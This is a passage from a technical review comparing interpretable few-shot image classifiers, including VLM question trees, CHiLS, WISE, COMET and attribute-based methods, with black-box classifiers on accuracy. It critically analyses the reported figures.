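To check whether these losses were due to chance, Mesabah and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times and recalculated both accuracies each time. All 12 losses remained statistically significant after a correction for 12 comparisons. The least certain is LLaMA's loss on traffic signs, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.3 points. LLaMA's accuracy has less room to fall there, since its direct answers are right only 37% of the time.

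The traffic-sign results also depend on the wording of the direct question. The researchers tried up to ten wordings, and the one in their main comparison happened to be the best for all three models on this dataset. With an average wording, GPT-4o scores 59.7%, only two points above its tree, and LLaMA scores 16.6%, half its score with the tree (33.2%). The researchers tested the tree with only one wording. On CIFAR-10, the direct question beats the tree for every model even with an average wording, so that result depends less on the wording.

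In another version, both methods also received written descriptions of the classes and the image. The tree then scored higher on traffic signs with GPT-4o (65.0% against 63.6%) and Qwen-VL (52.3% against 49.0%), but lower in the other ten comparisons. Traffic signs probably suit a tree of questions better than handwritten digits or cats do, because their designers built them from a few shapes, colours and symbols.

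The tree might do worse because the VLM sees only the possible answers to the current question, not the full list of classes. To test this, the researchers added the list to every question for GPT-4o. On small samples of 20 to 50 images per dataset, accuracy changed by −5 to +4 points, far too little to close most of the gaps.

Reasoning in steps lowered accuracy less when the VLM could choose its own steps. In a version without a tree, the VLM reasoned in free text before naming a class. This was more accurate than the tree in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but more accurate than the direct question in only three. Each comparison used only 100 images. The free-text version also showed the VLM all the classes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed branches. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports a similar lack of benefit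 from written reasoning after training. Models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning had almost the same accuracy on aircraft and cars as models fine-tuned to answer immediately.

### Knowing about hooves and seeing them

A VLM can answer a question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it misreads the photograph. To separate these causes, Mesabah and colleagues first gave the VLM only a class name and had it answer every question on the path to that class. They then asked the same questions with only a photograph.

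| Dataset | GPT-4o: name | GPT-4o: photo | Qwen-VL: name | Qwen-VL: photo | LLaMA: name | LLaMA: photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 75.2% | 50.5% | 49.3% |
| Digits | 80.0% | 63.2% | 51.6% | 24.0% | 35.8% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 89.7% | 100% | 82.3% | 100% | 57.7% |
| MSCOCO | 95.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 76.1% |

On average, the models scored higher when given the name than when given a photograph, by 9.5 points for GPT-4o, 13.8 for Qwen-VL and 12.6 for LLaMA. The gap was largest for LLaMA on CIFAR-10, where it answered every question correctly from the names but only 58% from photographs.

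Some of this gap may arise because a question's expected answer for a class can be wrong for many members of that class. In the 2025 tree for CIFAR-10, an animal with hooves is a deer if antlers are visible and a horse if they aren't. Most female deer have no antlers, so if the VLM correctly answers that a photograph of one shows no antlers, the tree leads to "horse" and the answer counts as a mistake.

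Handwritten digits have the same problem. The digit tree first splits digits by their number of loops, but some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open. Qwen-VL recognises 94.4% of the digits when asked directly, but correctly answers only 24.0% of the questions about their parts. It evidently doesn't need correct answers to these questions to recognise a digit.

The type of question matters too. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) report in *The LLM Bottleneck* that many open-source language models lack knowledge of even well-established biological taxonomies. A VLM built on such a model may recognise an anemone fish but fail to classify it as a vertebrate. This gap in knowledge would affect a tree with WordNet superclasses at its nodes more than one that asks about hooves and colours.

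### Wrong turns and unreadable answers

In a small test on MSCOCO, GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly but classified only 46% of the photographs correctly, because each path has about six questions and one wrong answer leads to the wrong class. Mistakes occur throughout the path. For traffic signs, the three models together answered 87% of the questions correctly at the root, 75% at the second level, 76% at the third, 87% at the fourth and 77% at the fifth.

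Other paths end because a program can't find any of the allowed answers in the VLM's reply. The image then counts as misclassified. The share of such images ranged from 11% (CIFAR-10) to 22% (MSCOCO). LLaMA caused most of these failures on both datasets, largely because it tended to answer yes-or-no questions with a full negative sentence instead of "no".

A more lenient program recovered some of these paths. The figures below are averages over the three models:

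| Dataset | Tree | Tree, lenient reading | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 38.5% | 40.0% | 51.8% |
| Digits | 23.9% | 28.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.7% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| MSCOCO | 30.0% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

Lenient reading closes between 8% and 22% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The rest must have other causes.

Mesabah and colleagues also looked for features of the tree associated with wrong answers. Nodes that split the remaining classes fairly evenly had an average accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 88.2% for lopsided ones. Yet the classical method, which picks the question with the highest information gain, favors even splits. When each class has one fixed answer, the gain equals the entropy of the split, so dividing eight classes into four and four gains 1 bit, while separating one class from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits.

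The researchers call this association weak and don't claim that even splits cause errors. It could arise because the answers to uneven splits are easier to guess. If eight classes are equally common and a question separates one from the rest, a model that always gives the answer for the larger group is right 87.5% of the time. With an even split, the same strategy is right half the time. The lower accuracy at even splits is therefore poor evidence that those questions are harder to answer from the image.

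### From 98.2% to 79.6%

In 2025, Elmansoury and colleagues reported that GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the traffic-sign questions correctly when given the name of the sign, and made no mistakes on 39 of the 43 signs. They concluded that the model understood the tree almost perfectly but failed to use this knowledge when classifying images. The corresponding figures in the 2026 paper are 79.6% and 17 signs.

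Neither paper explains the difference. Both groups gave the model the name, kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and averaged over the signs. Both trees have 65 nodes, so the later tree is probably the same or lightly revised. The wording of some questions may have changed, or the scoring may have become stricter. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o, which both groups used through a hosted service.

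Six signs account for nearly half of the errors in the later test: the end of the truck passing ban and five signs with arrows. GPT-4o answered only a third of the questions about each of them correctly. Mesabah and colleagues point out that the names of these signs don't fully determine what they look like. But in 2025, GPT-4o made no mistakes on any of the six.

At the lower figure of 79.6%, unclear questions and names may well cause more of GPT-4o's errors on traffic signs than poor vision does. GPT-4o would then disagree with the tree on a fifth of the questions from the name alone, and replacing the name with a photograph lowers its accuracy by only another 6.8 points. If it instead answers 98.2% of the questions correctly from the names and still misclassifies at least a third of the signs, the likely causes are its vision and the tree. The evidence for a gap between answering from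 names and answering from images is stronger on CIFAR-10, where GPT-4o answers 97.5% of the questions correctly from the names.

The classification results for traffic signs also differ between the papers. GPT-4o's tree accuracy is 50.1% in the 2025 paper and 57.7% in the later one, and its direct accuracy is 66.0% and 71.1%. This is probably because the 2025 paper averages over classes and the later one over images, and some signs have ten times as many images as others. For digits and CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images, GPT-4o's figures are the same in both papers.

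### CHiLS: scoring the branches with CLIP

*CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy but doesn't follow a path through it. It is designed for class names too broad for CLIP to match well to a photograph, such as one dataset's "large man-made outdoor things", which includes bridges, roads and castles. CHiLS gives CLIP the names of the subclasses, finds the one that fits best and returns the broad class it belongs to. To avoid relying entirely on the subclasses, it multiplies each subclass's probability by the probability of its broad class.

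This works very well when the right subclasses are known. On the dataset with the outdoor things, known subclasses raised accuracy from 59.6% to 85.3%, while GPT-3's guesses raised it to only 65.0%. GPT-3's lists raised average accuracy across all the datasets from 73.3% to 74.5%, but lowered it to 71.6% without the multiplication. Novack and colleagues expected little benefit where the classes are already specific.

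That is the situation in MYOPIA. Mesabah and colleagues adapted CHiLS by treating the branches at the root of each question tree as the broad classes:

| Dataset | CLIP | CHiLS with MYOPIA's branches |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Digits | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| MSCOCO | 69.6% | 66.9% |

Replacing broad names with specific ones can't help here, because CLIP already has the specific names, but the broad classes can still lower accuracy. For example, if CLIP gives "cat" 0.6 and "ship" 0.3, but gives "animal" 0.3 and "vehicle" 0.7, the products are 0.18 for cat and 0.21 for ship, so the answer changes from "cat" to "ship". CHiLS lost 10 points on CIFAR-10 even though, unlike greedy descent, it never excludes a class. Soft scoring therefore won't necessarily fix a tree whose branches match images poorly. For the digits, the researchers suspect that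 "number of loops" isn't a natural caption for CLIP to match.

### WISE: training a model on paths

Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, use decision trees to write training examples. A VLM learns from these examples to explain its answers step by step, and no tree is involved when it classifies a new image. WISE needs a labelled training set and a list of visual concepts, such as "yellow" or "has a long beak". For each training image, it works as follows:

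1. CLIP scores how well each concept fits the image. These scores, together with human labels where the dataset has them, determine which concepts count as present.
2. Averaging over all the images of a class shows which concepts are typical of it. A decision tree then finds a short path of typical concepts that separates the class from the others.
3. WISE keeps the concepts on this path that are present in the image. If they also fit images of other classes, it adds further concepts that are present.
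4. If some classes still fit, it adds concepts that are absent from the image and would be expected in those classes.
5. A template turns the list into sentences.

A hypothetical explanation for a lemon is that the fruit is yellow and oval and doesn't have a long, curved shape, which rules out a banana.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on these explanations. Its average accuracy over eight datasets was 82.7%, compared with 82.0% after training on the class labels alone. On the CUB birds, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.7%, and an explanation used about seven of the 312 available concepts. The gain is small, but it contrasts with the large losses in MYOPIA. A decision tree that classified the birds directly from CLIP's concept labels reached only 28.7%, so the tree was more useful for writing explanations than for making predictions.

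The concepts in the explanations agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time on average, up from 50.8% when the untrained model reasoned step by step. For birds, agreement was only 65.0%. Jiang and colleagues call this measure interpretability, but it measures whether the statements about the image are true, and a true statement may not have influenced the prediction. During training, WISE receives the correct class before it builds the path, so the examples justify known answers, although the model later has to write its explanation without being given the class.

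WISE is also not a few-shot method, since its class averages and trees come from full training sets.

### Possible repairs

Mesabah and colleagues tested only greedy descent on one fixed tree per dataset. They say other trees, especially shallower ones, might do better, and suggest trying soft scoring and backtracking when the VLM is unsure. They also caution that the results may not carry over to newer models. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 both date from 2024. A stronger VLM would presumably answer the tree's questions more accurately, but its direct answers would improve too, so the gap between the two methods could grow or shrink. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o than for Qwen-VL on every dataset.

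Several related systems avoid committing to one branch. The beam search of Nguyen and colleagues keeps several paths open, although its steps are vectors rather than questions. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) includes a text-only game of twenty questions about animals, in which the model guesses again from the full list after each answer. A wrong answer can mislead the model, but later answers can still lead it to the right animal. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses a separate four-choice question for each level of a taxonomy, so a mistake about a plant's family doesn't remove the right species from a later question, though the answers may contradict each other.

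Another approach is to compare similar classes only at the end. The training examples for *Fine-R1* (2026) list up to four candidates, compare them and then choose one. Short lists may help. *From Glance to Focus* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a VLM had chosen the wrong class from a long list, removing other classes often corrected the error, even if the wrong choice stayed on the list. A tree could perhaps shorten the list by having the VLM answer one or two easy questions and then choose directly among the remaining classes, although a mistake on the easy questions would still be final.

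The questions could also come from a source other than class names. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) had GPT-3 list useful attributes for each class and turned them into questions, without a fixed tree. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and Chan (2023) argue that question sets written this way are often poor, and report better accuracy with questions learned in CLIP's feature space. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) uses images to select words for each class. This raised zero-shot accuracy from 3% to 7.25% on a collection of plant and animal photographs. The vocabulary had about 600 attributes, which were mostly human-centred and didn't suit plants and animals well.

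Support images could serve a similar purpose in a few-shot tree. Before using the question about antlers, one could check whether the VLM gives the expected answer for the labelled photographs of deer. Five photographs would probably include a deer without antlers and expose the problem, but a single photograph of a stag would not.

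## Few-shot classifiers that explain without a path

Several few-shot classifiers explain their predictions without a tree. They compare the query image with all the classes at once, and the explanation shows which matching regions, body parts, learned visual concepts or named attributes they used in the comparison. Most have results on the same kind of N-way K-shot task as MetaDT.

### Matching regions

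Xue, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Region Comparison Network for Interpretable Few-shot Image Classification*, compare a query with a support image as follows:

1. A feature extractor divides each image into a 5-by-5 grid and computes a feature vector for each of the 25 regions.
2. For each region of the support image, the classifier finds the most similar region anywhere in the query, measured by cosine.
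3. A second network receives the features of both images and gives each of the 25 matches a weight.
4. The classifier multiplies each match by its weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

The explanation is a pair of heatmaps. One shows the weights on the support image, and the other shows the matching areas of the query. The heatmaps highlight the birds' heads in two photographs of phoebes (small flycatchers) and the wings in two photographs of Black Terns.

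On miniImageNet, the network reached 57.40% accuracy with one image per class and 75.19% with five. When all regions counted equally, accuracy fell to 49.30% and 55.51%. A single set of learned weights for all image pairs gave 55.97% and 72.80%, so adapting the weights to each pair added 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points.

The adaptive weights also make the explanation harder to trust. The second network's last step sets negative weights to zero, but apparently nothing makes the weights add up to the same total for every class. Suppose the query is a phoebe and there are only two regions:

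| Support image | Head match | Wing match | Head weight | Wing weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Black Tern | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

The phoebe matches better on average, but the tern has the higher total because its weights are larger. In principle, the second network could do most of the classifying by itself, and the heatmaps would still show matching heads and wings. That network receives both images, and training rewards a total near 1 when they show the same class and near 0 when they don't.

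A year later, *MTUNet*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, handled matching differently. Its classifier learns a few visual patterns from the base classes (seven for miniImageNet). For each new image, it maps where each pattern appears, averages the maps, and uses the average to determine which parts contribute to the image's single feature vector. A small network then takes the query's vector and a class's vector and returns a score between 0 and 1.

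In one example, both the support image and the query show a person on a horizontal bar. One pattern marks the head in both photographs, and another marks the hands gripping the bar. In a less successful example, a photograph of a goose scored 81% when compared with a beetle. Wang and colleagues suspect that one pattern responds to black areas and that the classifier recognised the goose by this pattern alone.

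That is a useful clue about what went wrong, but the maps can't confirm it. They show which areas mattered, but not whether color, shape or texture made them matter. The step from the two vectors to the score is harder to check than in the Region Comparison Network, where it is a sum.

MTUNet's accuracy on miniImageNet was 56.12% with one image and 71.93% with five. Wang and colleagues list SimpleShot, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, at 57.81% and 80.43%.

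### Comparing one body part at a time

Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020), in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, present COMET, which compares beaks with beaks and bellies with bellies. It relies on annotations in the CUB bird photographs that give the position of up to 15 body parts. COMET draws a box around each part and computes a separate feature vector for it, plus one for the whole image. Each class therefore has a prototype for every part. To classify a query, COMET adds up the distances between the query's parts and the class's prototypes:

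D(class) = Σ d(query's part j, class's prototype for part j)

The sum runs over all parts j, and the class with the smallest total wins.

The explanation ranks the parts by how closely they match the predicted class. On average over many photographs, the highest-ranked part was the nearly circular beak for the Parakeet Auklet, the striped belly for the Cape May Warbler, and the shaggy-crested forehead for the Belted Kingfisher.

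These examples make sense, but a close match isn't the same as a reason to prefer one class over another. Suppose COMET has to decide whether a bird is a warbler or a sparrow:

| Part | Distance to warbler | Distance to sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belly | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.7 | 2.1 |

COMET correctly chooses the warbler. It ranks the beak as the most important part because the beak has the smallest distance. But the beak fits both birds equally well, and only the belly separates them. Ranking the parts by the difference between the two columns would explain the choice better.

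Cao and colleagues tested the rankings numerically only on mouse cells, where groups of genes take the place of body parts. They worked out which groups distinguish each type of cell. On average, COMET's 20 highest-ranked groups of the 190 included 71% of those.

With five bird species per task, COMET reached 67.9% accuracy with one image per class and 85.3% with five. Prototypical Networks, the flat classifier that it extends, reached 57.1% and 76.1%. Some of this gain probably comes from combining several comparisons, regardless of whether they compare specific body parts. A vote among five Prototypical Networks, which don't use separate information about parts such as beaks or bellies, reached 64.0% and 82.3%. With a deeper feature extractor, the gain shrank from 10.8 to 5.8 points with one image per class.

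Zarei and Komeili object in *Interpretable Few-shot Learning with Online Attribute Selection* (2022) that COMET needs the position of every part in test images as well as training images. Someone would have to mark the beak in each new photograph before COMET could classify it. Cao and colleagues also tried a program that finds 30 landmarks in a photograph without any annotations. Accuracy fell to 64.8% and 82.0%, still slightly better than the best flat classifier in their comparison. But these landmarks have no names and often lie in the background, which removes much of the explanation.

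### Learned visual concepts

*Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (June 2025) presents LE-ProtoPNet, which needs no annotated parts. It is a few-shot model related to ProtoPNet, the treeless system that ProtoTree builds on. The model learns 312 visual concepts from the base classes, represents each as a vector, and scores how strongly each concept appears in the patches of an image. It then uses the 312 scores as a cosine classifier would, except that each score is supposed to have a visual meaning.

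Most of the model is DINO, a network trained on unlabelled photographs. Further training uses a technique called LoRA, which keeps DINO's weights fixed and adjusts small tables of extra weights. New classes require no additional training.

Explanations take the form "this looks like that". In one example, the support image shows a red bird with black and white wings. The paper interprets the image's five strongest concepts as red feathers, a red head, black around the eyes, a white flank, and black and white wings. One query image shares four of these concepts. Another shares only three, partly because the red feathers are hardly visible from that angle, and gets a lower similarity score. Both queries are classified correctly, and a reader can see why one match is weaker.

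The names are only a person's reading of the highlighted patches. A larger problem is that the model adds a second set of 312 numbers to the concept scores before it compares the images, and the explanation leaves them out. These numbers come from several layers of the network and have no concepts attached. If the score for concept 65 is 0.2 and the second number is 0.7, the comparison uses 0.9, most of which has nothing to do with the highlighted red feathers. The second set affects predictions, since accuracy in tests on birds with one image per class was 83.43% for the full model and 79.80% for a version without it.

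On miniImageNet, LE-ProtoPNet reached 81.34% accuracy with one image per class and 87.17% with five, both higher than MetaDT. But DINO is normally trained on ImageNet, so its training data probably included unlabelled photographs of miniImageNet's novel classes. The paper compares LE-ProtoPNet only with other self-explaining models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

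The one-image result is also suspiciously sensitive to the settings:

| Number of concepts | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.00% | 84.74% |
| 312 | 81.34% | 87.17% |
| 400 | 72.85% | 86.29% |
| 500 | 72.93% | 84.63% |
| 1,000 | 74.51% | 86.91% |

Changing the number of LoRA modules from three to one, six or eight similarly lowers one-image accuracy to about 73%. It is hard to see why using exactly 312 concepts and exactly three modules should each raise accuracy by seven or eight points with one image, but by much less with five. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Until somebody repeats the experiment, about 74% seems a safer estimate for one image per class.

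### Named attributes

Attributes such as "black crown" have a meaning before training, so nobody has to infer one afterwards. Zarei and Komeili train a network on the base classes to predict the 312 attributes of the CUB birds. Unlike COMET, their system needs no annotations for novel classes. It predicts the attributes of the support images, averages them for each class, and assigns a query to the class whose attributes are closest to its own.

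Before the comparison, a second network receives the averages for all five classes and selects the attributes to use in this task. It learned to do this on practice tasks from the base classes. This gives it an advantage over a classical decision tree, which learns only from the support images.

All the systems in this table use the same type of small feature extractor on CUB:

| Classifier | Accuracy, one image | Attributes used | Accuracy, five images | Attributes used |
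|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 52.4% | 312 | 69.5% | 312 |
| Selected attributes | 56.3% | 97 | 71.4% | 219 |
| Selected, with a penalty for each attribute | 55.0% | 44 | 70.2% | 73 |
| Matching Networks (flat) | 60.3% | none | 74.2% | none |

Selecting attributes makes the classifier more accurate and the explanation shorter, but 44 attributes are still a lot to read compared with the eight or so choices on a ProtoTree path. The attribute predictions are also numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, so they may carry information that the attribute names don't express, a problem called concept leakage.

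To close the accuracy gap with flat classifiers, Zarei and Komeili let the system add unnamed, learned attributes when the named ones seem inadequate for a task. With one image per class, this raised accuracy on CUB to 60.5%, and half of the tasks used only named attributes. Users can still tell which predictions have a complete explanation.

Named attributes also let users correct mistakes. If the system wrongly predicts a black crown, a user can change the value and run the comparison again. Zarei and Komeili simulated this by replacing 5% or 10% of the selected attributes of misclassified birds with the true values, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. No people took part, so the result assumes that users would know the right values.

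Attribute labels for the base classes are expensive, and most image collections have none. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (July 2026) presents a method that uses CLIP to avoid needing them. CLIP scores how well each word or phrase in a large descriptive pool fits the support images. A simple classifier trained on these scores ranks the phrases for each class, and the highest-ranked ones form the class's description. CLIP then compares a new image with the descriptions of all the classes.

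Choosing attributes by looking at the images helps when the images are unusual. A language model given only the class name describes strawberries as red, which is misleading for pencil sketches. Attributes chosen from the sketches include "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

The paper tests the method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, so the results can't be compared with those for five-way tasks. The main rivals are CoOp, which replaces the words of CLIP's text prompt with learned numbers that nobody can read, and WiSE-FT, which averages CLIP's original weights with fine-tuned ones:

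| Images per class | Selected attributes | CoOp | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.13% | 57.15% | 58.30% |
| 2 | 60.92% | 57.81% | 59.08% |
| 4 | 61.13% | 59.99% | 60.48% |
| 8 | 61.39% | 61.56% | 61.85% |
| 16 | 61.35% | 62.95% | 62.84% |

Selecting attributes takes less than a minute, while CoOp takes 14 hours. With eight or more images, both competing methods are more accurate. More images improve the ranking of the phrases, but the method can't learn anything that the phrases don't describe.

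The attributes account for only about five points of the 60.13%. CLIP reaches 55.31% from the class names alone, without any support images. With attributes alone and one image per class, accuracy is only 23.17%, even when each class uses the whole pool of phrases. The 60.13% must therefore come from prompts that also contain the class name. An explanation such as "heart-shaped, dotted" leaves out the class name, "strawberry", which contributes more to the accuracy than the attributes do.

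The paper makes the same criticism of descriptions written by language models. One widely used set of descriptions gives 59.47% accuracy with the class names and 15.50% without them. The paper recommends that anyone who claims to classify by attributes also report accuracy without the names, which seems sensible.

Tree of Attributes Prompt Learning, another method for vision-language models, organises its descriptions of each class as a tree. It gives no decision path, because the classifier doesn't choose between branches to reach a class.

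### Five explanations of one mistake

The differences are easiest to see on a single image. Suppose a malamute is standing on grass in the shade of a tree, and each system mistakes it for an African hunting dog. The explanations below are invented, but each has the form that the system would produce:

| Type of explanation | What a user might see | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Matching regions | The flank and the grass match the support image | Whether colour, shape or texture matched |
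| Body parts | The back matches best, then the tail | What about the back matched |
| Learned concepts | Concepts 12 and 87 are strong on the flank in both images | What the two concepts mean |
| Named attributes | Both animals have "patches" and "long legs" | Where in the image the patches are |
| Superclass path | Entity, animal, canine, African hunting dog | What made the dog look like an African hunting dog |

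Of the five, only the region heatmap shows the influence of the grass. The attributes show the other mistake more clearly, since a malamute doesn't have a patchy coat. A user who sees "patches" in the list can look at the photograph, notice the leaf shadows, and correct the attribute. From the heatmap alone, the flank would look like a reasonable place to find evidence.

This weakness underlies Zhang and colleagues' objection that heatmaps show which part of an image a model used but not why it decided as it did. Zarei and Komeili give the example of a heatmap that covers a bird's head. The heatmap would be the same whether the model used the beak's shape, the beak's colour or the eye's colour. Their own system lists a white eye, a black forehead and a black crown for the same bird.

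The objection is correct, but MetaDT's path doesn't answer the question either. "Canine, then African hunting dog" lists the tree's choices without giving visual evidence for any of them, so the heatmap is more informative on this point.

The path adds an order, from general to specific. A flat list of attributes doesn't show that long legs, for instance, may help to rule out a vase without helping to tell the two dogs apart. The heatmaps at each node in MetaDT's journal version show both order and location, but they don't name a feature.

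None of the few-shot systems described here combines a decision path with named visual evidence for each choice. Attaching named attributes to each node would add that evidence. The explanation at the canine node could then list "patches" as the reason for choosing African hunting dog, and the user would know both which choice was wrong and what to correct. The question trees in MYOPIA come close, since each answer names a visible feature, but they use no support images.

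## Accuracy and cost against black-box few-shot classifiers

On miniImageNet with one labelled image per class, MetaDT scored 69% in 2022. Black-box classifiers now score 99% on the same 20 test classes. Nearly all of this gain comes from models trained on far more data, so it is poor evidence of how much a decision path reduces accuracy. Measuring that requires comparing a tree with a flat classifier that uses the same features. In such comparisons, the tree ranges from two percentage points more accurate to well over ten points less accurate.

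### Black-box classifiers in 2026

Most few-shot classifiers now start from a large pretrained model instead of training a feature extractor on base classes. The simplest apply a cosine classifier to the features of an image encoder such as DINOv2. Others adapt a VLM such as CLIP. ProKeR, for example, uses CLIP to match the query to the class names, then corrects the result using the support images. VLMs that generate text, such as Qwen3-VL, can also take the labelled support images and the query in a single prompt and output a class.

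*Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on twelve datasets. Six are standard, including miniImageNet and the CUB bird dataset. The other six show Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and Arabic sign language, most of which VLMs recognise poorly from the class names alone. Each result is an average over 1,000 tasks with five classes and one query image.

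| Classifier | Support images per class | Uses class names | miniImageNet | Average of the six unusual datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine classifier | 1 | no | 86.5% | 56.1% |
| SigLIP, cosine classifier | 1 | no | 91.3% | 72.6% |
| DINOv2, cosine classifier | 1 | no | 93.0% | 63.7% |
| CLIP, names only | 0 | yes | 95.5% | 35.2% |
| ProKeR | 1 | yes | 98.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, names only | 0 | yes | 99.1% | 57.0% |
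| Qwen3-VL, single prompt | 1 | yes | 85.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL with DeCoDe | 1 | no | 94.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL with DeCoDe and a topic | 1 | yes | 99.0% | 85.2% |

Wang and colleagues' method, DeCoDe, requires no training and breaks a task into pairs of images. It shows the VLM the query and one support image, and asks whether both belong to the same class. The VLM computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could write next, and DeCoDe takes the logit for "Yes". It repeats this for each support image and predicts the class with the highest average logit, even if the VLM would have answered "No" to every pair.

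The logit works much better than a confidence score generated by the VLM. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-VL for a number from 0 to 100 instead, average accuracy on six datasets fell from 85.1% to 71.8%.

DeCoDe also benefits from a hint about the topic, such as asking about the same "yoga pose" or "bird species" instead of the same "class". Without class names, this raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on yoga poses from 67.5% to 89.6%, probably because "the same class" is ambiguous. Two photographs of different poses could count as the same class because both show yoga. The hint's wording can affect accuracy a lot. On the Arabic signs, "sign language" gave 86.6%, "Arabic sign language" gave only 66.4%, and "hand gesture", a hint generated by Qwen3-VL, gave 90.0%.

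Researchers disagree about how well VLMs learn from support images in a single prompt. In the DeCoDe experiments, all three VLMs did worse on the standard datasets when the prompt included a support image for each class than when it gave only the class names. With five images per class instead of one, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on three of the unusual datasets fell from 73.9% to 50.2%, while DeCoDe's rose from 80.6% to 85.8%. By contrast, Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) find in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that a few examples in the prompt let such models match or surpass CLIP with adapters that store the support images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that studies of this kind often reach conflicting conclusions because they test the models differently.

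Asking for reasons seems to make the task harder. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on classifying images from a few examples, with explanations that ranged from none to statements in formal logic. Explaining was harder for the models than predicting. In the DeCoDe experiments, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons in writing before it answers scored 44.7% on three unusual datasets, compared with 75.1% for the standard version, though a limit of 600 words or word fragments may have cut some of the reasoning short.

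### Why the 99% is misleading

MetaDT's feature extractor was trained on the 64 base classes of miniImageNet, which contain 38,400 small photographs. The cosine classifier scored 67.0% with that extractor's features and 93.0% with DINOv2's. The classifier is essentially the same in both cases, so the 26-point gain comes from the features. Nobody has published results for MetaDT's tree with DINOv2's features, and the tree might gain just as much.

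The methods also differ in whether they use class names. Qwen3-VL identifies 80.1% of the flying insects from the species names, without any support images. DeCoDe uses the same model with one photograph per species and no names, and identifies 33.9%. MetaDT also uses names, but its word vectors from 2014 contain far less information about what things look like than Qwen3-VL does.

The largest problem is that the pretrained models have probably seen the test classes. Qwen3-VL scores 99.1% on miniImageNet without any support images, so adding them can barely improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that when another group made CLIP forget the test classes, the accuracy of existing few-shot methods dropped substantially.

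The unusual datasets reduce this problem but don't remove it. All six are public, and Qwen3-VL averages 57.0% from class names alone, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Arabic sign language is the cleanest test, because names alone give only 21.3%. With one support image per class, DeCoDe with a topic reaches 82.0% on this dataset, and the cosine classifier on SigLIP's features reaches 48.2%. This is good evidence that a VLM can learn a new class from one image.

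Across all six unusual datasets, though, DeCoDe without names or a topic has little advantage over the much simpler cosine classifier on SigLIP's features. It averages 68.9%, 73.8% and 74.0% with the three VLMs, compared with 72.6% for the cosine classifier.

### Trees and flat classifiers on the same features

The next table pairs each tree with a flat classifier that uses the same features or the same VLM. The NBDT figures are for the larger of the two networks Wan and colleagues tested. The flat version had the same extra training as the tree. For the MYOPIA question trees, the flat classifier is GPT-4o answering a direct question. CIFAR-10 is the dataset where GPT-4o's tree lost the least accuracy.

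| Tree | Test | Descent | Tree | Flat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDT, one image per class | miniImageNet | soft | 69.1% | 67.0% | +2.1 |
| MetaDT, five images per class | miniImageNet | soft | 83.4% | 84.5% | −1.1 |
| MetaDT without word knowledge, five images | miniImageNet | soft | 81.1% | 84.5% | −3.4 |
| NBDT, many images | TinyImageNet | soft | 67.7% | 68.5% | −0.8 |
| NBDT, many images | TinyImageNet | greedy | 64.4% | 68.5% | −4.1 |
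| MYOPIA, no images | CIFAR-10 | greedy | 76.0% | 87.9% | −11.9 |

Only MetaDT with one image per class beats the flat classifier it is paired with, and it has the advantage of using class names. The row without word knowledge, which uses averaged prototypes, comes closest to isolating the effect of the tree.

ProtoTree is missing because Nauta and colleagues compared it with classifiers built on other networks, and HCEP is missing because Nguyen and colleagues show its accuracies only in charts.

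Running a tree alongside a flat classifier could still be worthwhile if the two failed on different images. MetaDT's hybrid gains a little this way, but the question trees have much less to add. Across all four datasets and three VLMs, Mesabah and colleagues count 465 cases in which only the tree was right and 3,783 in which only the direct question was. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would raise the direct question's accuracy by just four percentage points.

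### How errors accumulate

With greedy descent, every node on the path has to be right. Let p₁ be the share of images that the first node sends the right way, p₂ the share of those images that the second node also sends the right way, and so on. The accuracy of a path with d nodes is then

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_d

If every node has the same accuracy p, this becomes p^d:

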